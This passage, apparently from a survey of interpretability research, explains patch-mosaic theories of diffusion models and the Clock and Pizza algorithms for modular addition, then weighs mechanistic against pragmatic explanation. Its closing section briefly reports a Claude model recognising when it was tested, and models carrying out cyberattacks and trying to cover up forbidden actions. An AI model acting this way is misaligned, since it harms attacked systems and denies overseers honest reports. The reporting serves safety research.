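where σ is the noise level. Training pictures closer to x get more weight, and this preference becomes sharper as the noise falls.

Suppose each picture is a single pixel, the two training pictures have brightness 0 and 10, and the noisy pixel has brightness 6. At σ = 10 the weights are about 0.475 and 0.525, so the estimate is 5.25. At σ = 1 the second picture gets more than 99.99 per cent of the weight, and the estimate is almost 10. Since generation keeps moving the pixels towards the estimate, it ends at a training picture. A model can therefore produce new images only because its network does not reach the lowest possible loss.

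### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli attribute this failure to two constraints in convolutional networks, which apply the same small grids of weights at every position in a picture. The first is locality, meaning that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it. The second is equivariance, meaning that if the noisy picture shifts, the estimate shifts with it. The network therefore has to treat the same neighbourhood the same way wherever it occurs.

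The best estimate that satisfies both constraints is again a weighted average, but now each pixel has its own weights. These depend on how closely the pixel's neighbourhood matches patches of the same size from anywhere in any training picture. Two distant pixels can therefore move towards patches from different pictures. At the end, every pixel has the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its neighbourhood, so the output is a mosaic of patches that fit together locally.

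The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels. The rule requires every pixel to have the majority colour in its neighbourhood. A picture can have a broad black band on a white background, because a black pixel at the edge of the band has six black pixels and three white ones in its neighbourhood. It cannot have a single black dot, because eight of the nine pixels in the dot's neighbourhood are white. A perfect learner could produce only the two training pictures, but the number of pictures the constrained learner can produce grows exponentially with picture size.

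The theory doesn't predict the size of the neighbourhoods, so Kamb and Ganguli fitted it to trained networks. They found that it shrinks during generation, to less than about 5 pixels in the late stages. Real networks also break equivariance near the borders, where the padding around a picture reveals a pixel's position, so the researchers adjusted the formula there.

They then gave the same noise to the theory and to trained networks, and measured agreement with r², which is 1 if the theory predicts every pixel exactly. They report a median r² of about 0.95 for the best-predicted convolutional network on each of four datasets, although some of the paper's detailed results are as low as 0.90. The theory predicts individual pictures, many of them unlike anything in the training data.

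The theory is less accurate for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect each other directly. For one such network, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the median score was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a perfect learner on the same pictures. In the largest group of cases, the network's output strongly resembled the predicted mosaic but showed a more coherent object.

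The theory also explains a well-known fault of image generators, the wrong number of limbs. Networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the theory predicted the same mistakes from the same noise. In the late stages, the neighbourhoods are so small that two areas of the picture can each develop into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. This is good evidence that the theory holds for small convolutional networks. Extra fingers in images from large generators may have a similar cause, but those models often have attention layers, and the theory fits such networks less well.

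Kamb and Ganguli's theory comes close to explaining how the networks generate images, since it predicts individual new images. However, they derived it from general constraints and took only the neighbourhood sizes from the trained networks. Li and colleagues' bracket models show that a reliable predictor of a model's behaviour need not describe its computation.

If the theory is roughly right, it also suggests why a generated picture's overall similarity to a training picture is a poor guide to its source. One output can combine patches from many training pictures, and a large collection contains many nearly interchangeable patches of sky or cloth. If one picture is removed, similar patches from others can replace the ones it supplied. This would fit attribution decay, but neither pair of researchers tested the connection.

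### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, dispute where the first constraint, locality, comes from. They point out that transformers also generate new pictures, although their design doesn't impose locality, and that even many convolutional networks can draw on the whole picture. They propose that networks learn to use nearby pixels because nearby pixels are correlated in the training data.

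The argument starts from the Wiener filter, the best estimate that is a fixed weighted sum of the noisy pixel values. Suppose two pixels each vary around zero with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. If the pixels are uncorrelated, the best estimate of the first is 0.5 times its noisy value, and the second is not used. If their correlation is 0.8, the best estimate is about 0.40 times the first noisy value plus 0.24 times the second. The filter therefore uses another pixel only if the data make it informative.

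In varied photographs, the pixels that help predict a given pixel are mostly near it. In centred faces, one eye also helps predict the other, and Lukoianov and colleagues found that trained networks respond to such distant pixels. They also edited training pictures imperceptibly to correlate distant pixels, and networks trained on the edited pictures became sensitive to those pixels. This test is strong evidence that the data can determine which pixels a network uses. In the revised version of their paper, they conclude that the main role of a network's design is to capture the locality already present in the data.

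A network's design still limits the images it can generate. One of Kamb and Ganguli's networks could use at most a 17 × 17 area of a 32 × 32 picture, and it produced less structured faces than a network that could use the whole picture. The theory best described the second network in a version without equivariance, where patches must come from the same position in the training pictures. This fits the proposal that the data matter, because eyes and mouths appear in similar places across centred faces.

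Training labels can also affect what a model generates. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on scenes with one to three simple objects, then tested whether they could generate scenes with more. A model whose labels gave the position of every object could place up to seven. A model of similar design, trained on the same pictures with labels that gave the position of only one random object in each, could place only two. In the first model, the estimate for each part of the picture depended mainly on nearby labels, but in the second it didn't. When Bradley rebuilt the second model to enforce locality for both pixels and labels, it could place nine objects. Locality therefore helped cause the improvement, and the network had not learned it from the pictures alone. In SDXL, a large text-to-image model, Bradley found that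 pixels depended mostly on their surroundings, but there was little sign that each depended on only part of the prompt.

### How close the theories come

Niedoba and colleagues show that the rival patch theories are versions of one formula, which averages training pictures weighted by how closely they match the noisy picture. The theories differ in which pixels they compare, which pixels each average fills in, and which collection of pictures they use. Niedoba and colleagues improved on the earlier versions by weighting some pixels more than others, fitting these weights to a trained network, and adding generated pictures to the collection. They measured how well each method predicted the outputs of a different network given the same noise. The table gives r², which is negative when a prediction is worse than always guessing the average value.

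| Method | CIFAR-10 photographs | Human faces | Animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect learner | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Improved patch method | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Another trained network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Kamb and Ganguli's version scored 0.66 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and Lukoianov and colleagues' version scored 0.69. The figures near 0.95 came from simpler networks without attention, so they don't apply to the networks in this comparison.

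The Wiener filter uses only the mean and covariance of the training set, with no patches, yet its r² is close to that of the improved patch method. Patches still help, as the patch method had a clearly lower mean squared error on all three datasets. But part of that advantage comes from fitting its weights to a trained network, which makes it less of an explanation from first principles than the theories it improves on. The outputs of two separately trained networks also match each other much better than any of these formulas matches a network's output, so the networks must share some regularity that the formulas miss.

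## Modular addition: what a recovered mechanism adds

Kamb and Ganguli derived their patch theory from constraints on a network's design. For a much simpler task, addition modulo 113, researchers have worked out the computation from a trained network's weights. Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons to do this addition. The network receives two numbers and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers.

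### A table of sums and units that respond in waves

Modular addition is close to a best case for dataset inspection. The training data are the correct sums for 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and one rule describes every example. The trained network also gets nearly all the other sums right, so the same rule predicts its answers.

But a network can also fit the training sums by memorising them, and at first this one did. It soon got nearly all of them right but failed on most of the sums left out of training. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes over the training data. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. The training data stayed the same throughout, so reading them could not reveal which solution the network was using.

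Nanda and colleagues also recorded what the units respond to. As either input number increases, the first neuron's activation rises and falls in a regular wave that completes 42 cycles over the 113 numbers. One part of the attention layer follows a wave with 35 cycles. The embeddings of the input numbers consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the rest of the network mainly uses five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Labelling the first neuron "frequency 42" would be correct, but it would not explain how a wave helps to add two numbers.

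### Addition as rotation

Each frequency k arranges the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The embedding stores the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of the wrapping. The attention layer and the neurons combine the positions according to two identities from school trigonometry:

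cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights then turn these two values into

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens only when c is the right answer.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2, with the single frequency k = 1. Each number is then 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the last. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for its sine, which is the position of 2. The scores are:

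| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers, one such wave would separate the answers poorly, because an answer off by one would still score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from its five frequencies. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

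### Replacing and removing parts

A sum of five such cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency closely matched the activation. They also found that the output weights use almost nothing from the neurons except ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. To check that the network computes its scores this way, they then replaced or removed parts of it and measured the loss.

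| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 neurons replaced by their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| All but the ten directions removed from the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| All but the five frequencies removed from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| The ten directions removed from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than guessing without the ten directions. The other changes had little effect or even helped, which suggests that they removed mostly interference. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

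These tests are more thorough than most steering experiments, because the researchers checked both that the proposed parts are enough and that the network fails without them. They also show that someone who knows the algorithm can predict more than the network's answers, which can be predicted from the table of sums alone. That person can also predict the scores of the wrong answers, and that removing frequency 42 will do damage while removing frequency 43 will not.

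### What happened before the jump in accuracy

Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from each copy's scores and measured the loss on the training sums. This should have little effect on a network that has memorised its answers, but should make one that uses the algorithm fail.

During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the sums without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, removing those frequencies hurt its performance more and more, although accuracy on new sums barely changed. The network was building the algorithm while it still held the memorised answers. It lost those answers between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, and accuracy on new sums jumped only at this stage.

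Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. The algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so shrinking the weights favours the algorithm. With less weight decay, networks took much longer to generalise, and without weight decay or a similar penalty they never did. This explanation is about training, and it depends on the learning rule as much as on the data. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites the case to show that work on mechanisms can also explain how networks learn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the change a transition "from rote memorization to principled understanding". If that is right, the transition was slow, because the two solutions coexisted for thousands of passes through the data.

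### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can learn more than one algorithm for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They call the algorithm described above the Clock. It requires the network to multiply sines and cosines from the two inputs, which attention can do. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles and added correctly, but the second averaged the two positions instead of adding the angles.

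The average lies inside the circle, at

½(Eₐ + E_b) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)]

where Eₐ and E_b are the positions of a and b. The part in square brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza. To find the slice, a network needs absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The two algorithms give each answer these scores:

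Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Both are highest for the right answer, but the Pizza score also depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Here is the right answer's score for four sums that all equal 2 modulo 7, again with one frequency:

| Sum | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
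| 6 + 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

When two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre, where a Pizza network can hardly distinguish one line from another. The network compensates by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle at a time. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy fell to zero when the two inputs differed by certain amounts, as the Pizza formula predicts, and the formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. In the ordinary transformer, accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

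The Clock formula still accounted for 75 per cent in the same network, even though that network does not use it. A researcher who knew only the Clock might have accepted this as a decent but imperfect fit. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend testing every such explanation against explicit alternatives. Their title refers to a study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead salmon. SAEs can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and so can other methods, even some that intervene on the network.

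A network's design largely determined which algorithm it learned. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of its learned attention a network could use. Networks that could use more tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. Some networks may combine the two algorithms. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met the researchers' standard for a circle. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left how those networks work for later study.

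The 100 BERT models also learned different rules from the same data, but their answers to some sentence pairs revealed the difference. Clock and Pizza networks can give the same answer to every possible input, so telling them apart requires examining their scores or intervening on the networks.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), disputes how deep the difference is. It argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In the networks, each frequency similarly raises the scores of a scattered set of answers, and the correct answer is the one whose score every frequency raises.

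This is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues found. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the Clock and Pizza accounts start from the same circular embeddings and differ in what happens to them afterwards. The networks are alike in how they combine several frequencies. But predicting which sums will fail when only one circle is left requires knowing whether the network adds angles or averages positions.

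### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in different networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that many incompatible explanations can fit a single network. They studied XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One can compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same results through different intermediate steps.

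The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when run alone, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in a circuit as a simple logical operation, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

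They also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for places in the network where its intermediate steps might occur. To test a match, they changed the activity at those places to represent a different intermediate result, then checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different matches in total. In further experiments with wider layers the numbers grew, and no network had only one valid interpretation of its circuits.

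XOR may be unusually easy to explain in several competing ways, since it has only four possible inputs. Researchers found fewer explanations when they trained a network on up to four logical functions at once. Nanda's algorithm had to match 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs. It also passed a test that the circuit search did not include, because the network failed when Nanda's team removed the parts that the algorithm uses.

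The problem also arises outside logical functions. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody has searched through all the possible explanations of the adding networks. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza because one network's scores did not fit the Clock. Several mechanisms can fit all the measurements someone has made inside a network, just as two rules can fit 5,000 old letters equally well.

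### The recipe, the parts or the results

Researchers have long disagreed about which kind of explanation to look for. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that a programmer can define and train an image classifier in under 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights that hold knowledge about the visual world. They conclude that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that produces them. On this view, the compact explanation of a large network is its data, objective and learning rule.

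The adding networks partly support this view. The recipe is short, weight decay helps explain why a network stops relying on memory, and the design makes one algorithm more likely than another. But researchers could link the design to the Clock and the Pizza only after they had found both algorithms inside trained networks. The mechanism here is also short enough to describe with one formula and five frequencies. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is stronger for a large language model, because a complete description of what it has learned might be about as long as its weights.

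Mechanist philosophers such as Carl Craver would not accept the recipe as an explanation of how the network adds. They think explaining a behaviour requires identifying the parts that produce it, what each part does and how the parts are organised. They test whether something is one of these parts by changing it and observing the behaviour, and by changing the behaviour and observing the part. Nanda's account meets most of this standard. Mechanists also distinguish how something could work from how it actually works. The Clock is a good example of how the network with fixed attention could work, because it gets every sum right but is not the computation that network performs.

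However, finding the parts that matter to a behaviour does not explain how they produce it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old computer chip running three video games. They removed one transistor at a time and found some whose removal stopped only one of the games. Calling one of these the "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong, because a transistor performs a simple electrical step that isn't specific to any game. A feature that has a plausible label and changes a model's output when steered could be misinterpreted in the same way. The adding network's parts are better understood because the researchers tested a formula for the whole computation, from the embeddings to the scores.

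Pragmatists ask only whether an explanation allows successful prediction and control. They can accept thousands of circuits for XOR, as long as the one they use works. To predict the adding network's answers, they can ignore the mechanism and use a table of sums. The mechanism becomes useful to them when they want to remove part of the network or follow its training. This position is reasonable when researchers can test every possible input. They can't do that with a language model, and two explanations that have predicted equally well so far may give different predictions for the next input.

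There is also a practical case for explaining behaviour through the data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the distinctive use of data attribution is explanation. A ranking of documents by influence applies only to the training run that produced it, but if researchers work out what the influential documents have in common, they can look for that property in other data.

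Their main example is an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the half of the documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by a third, but it also made the model worse at predicting text. Passages in a toxic context had scored highly, but so had isolated odd tokens in harmless text and common function words. Separating these allowed Coalson and colleagues to penalise only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens during training, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

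Even so, Matlin and colleagues warn that when a change to the data has the intended effect, this does not confirm the explanation that motivated the change. They say that how the data shape the model's computation is a separate question that needs its own evidence. Attribution can reveal little about the adding network, because every training example follows the same rule.

### The retreat from complete accounts

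The leading laboratories have recently moved towards the pragmatic position. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and others at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering and would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure their progress on them. In a talk on the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda discussed Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could recognise when it was being tested. A simple difference between activations had helped in that work, although the researchers had nothing like a complete account of the model.

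Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Another is that models have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

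These reasons are about urgency and don't imply that a complete account is impossible. Nanda and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that their analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network was tiny and had a single task. For an investigation, a partial account may be enough. To find out why a model attacked a computer system, investigators may need to know what it represented about its situation at the time, but not how it adds numbers.

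While some researchers have become more pessimistic about complete accounts, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, including the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars that he had helped to describe. He blames flaws in InceptionV1's design and weak tools for examining it. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, and that most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights are now understandable.

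Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons directly, without first training an SAE to untangle them. They would still have to work out what the neurons compute together. Nanda and colleagues matched most neurons in their network to a single frequency each, but a network can have such neurons whether it adds by the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.
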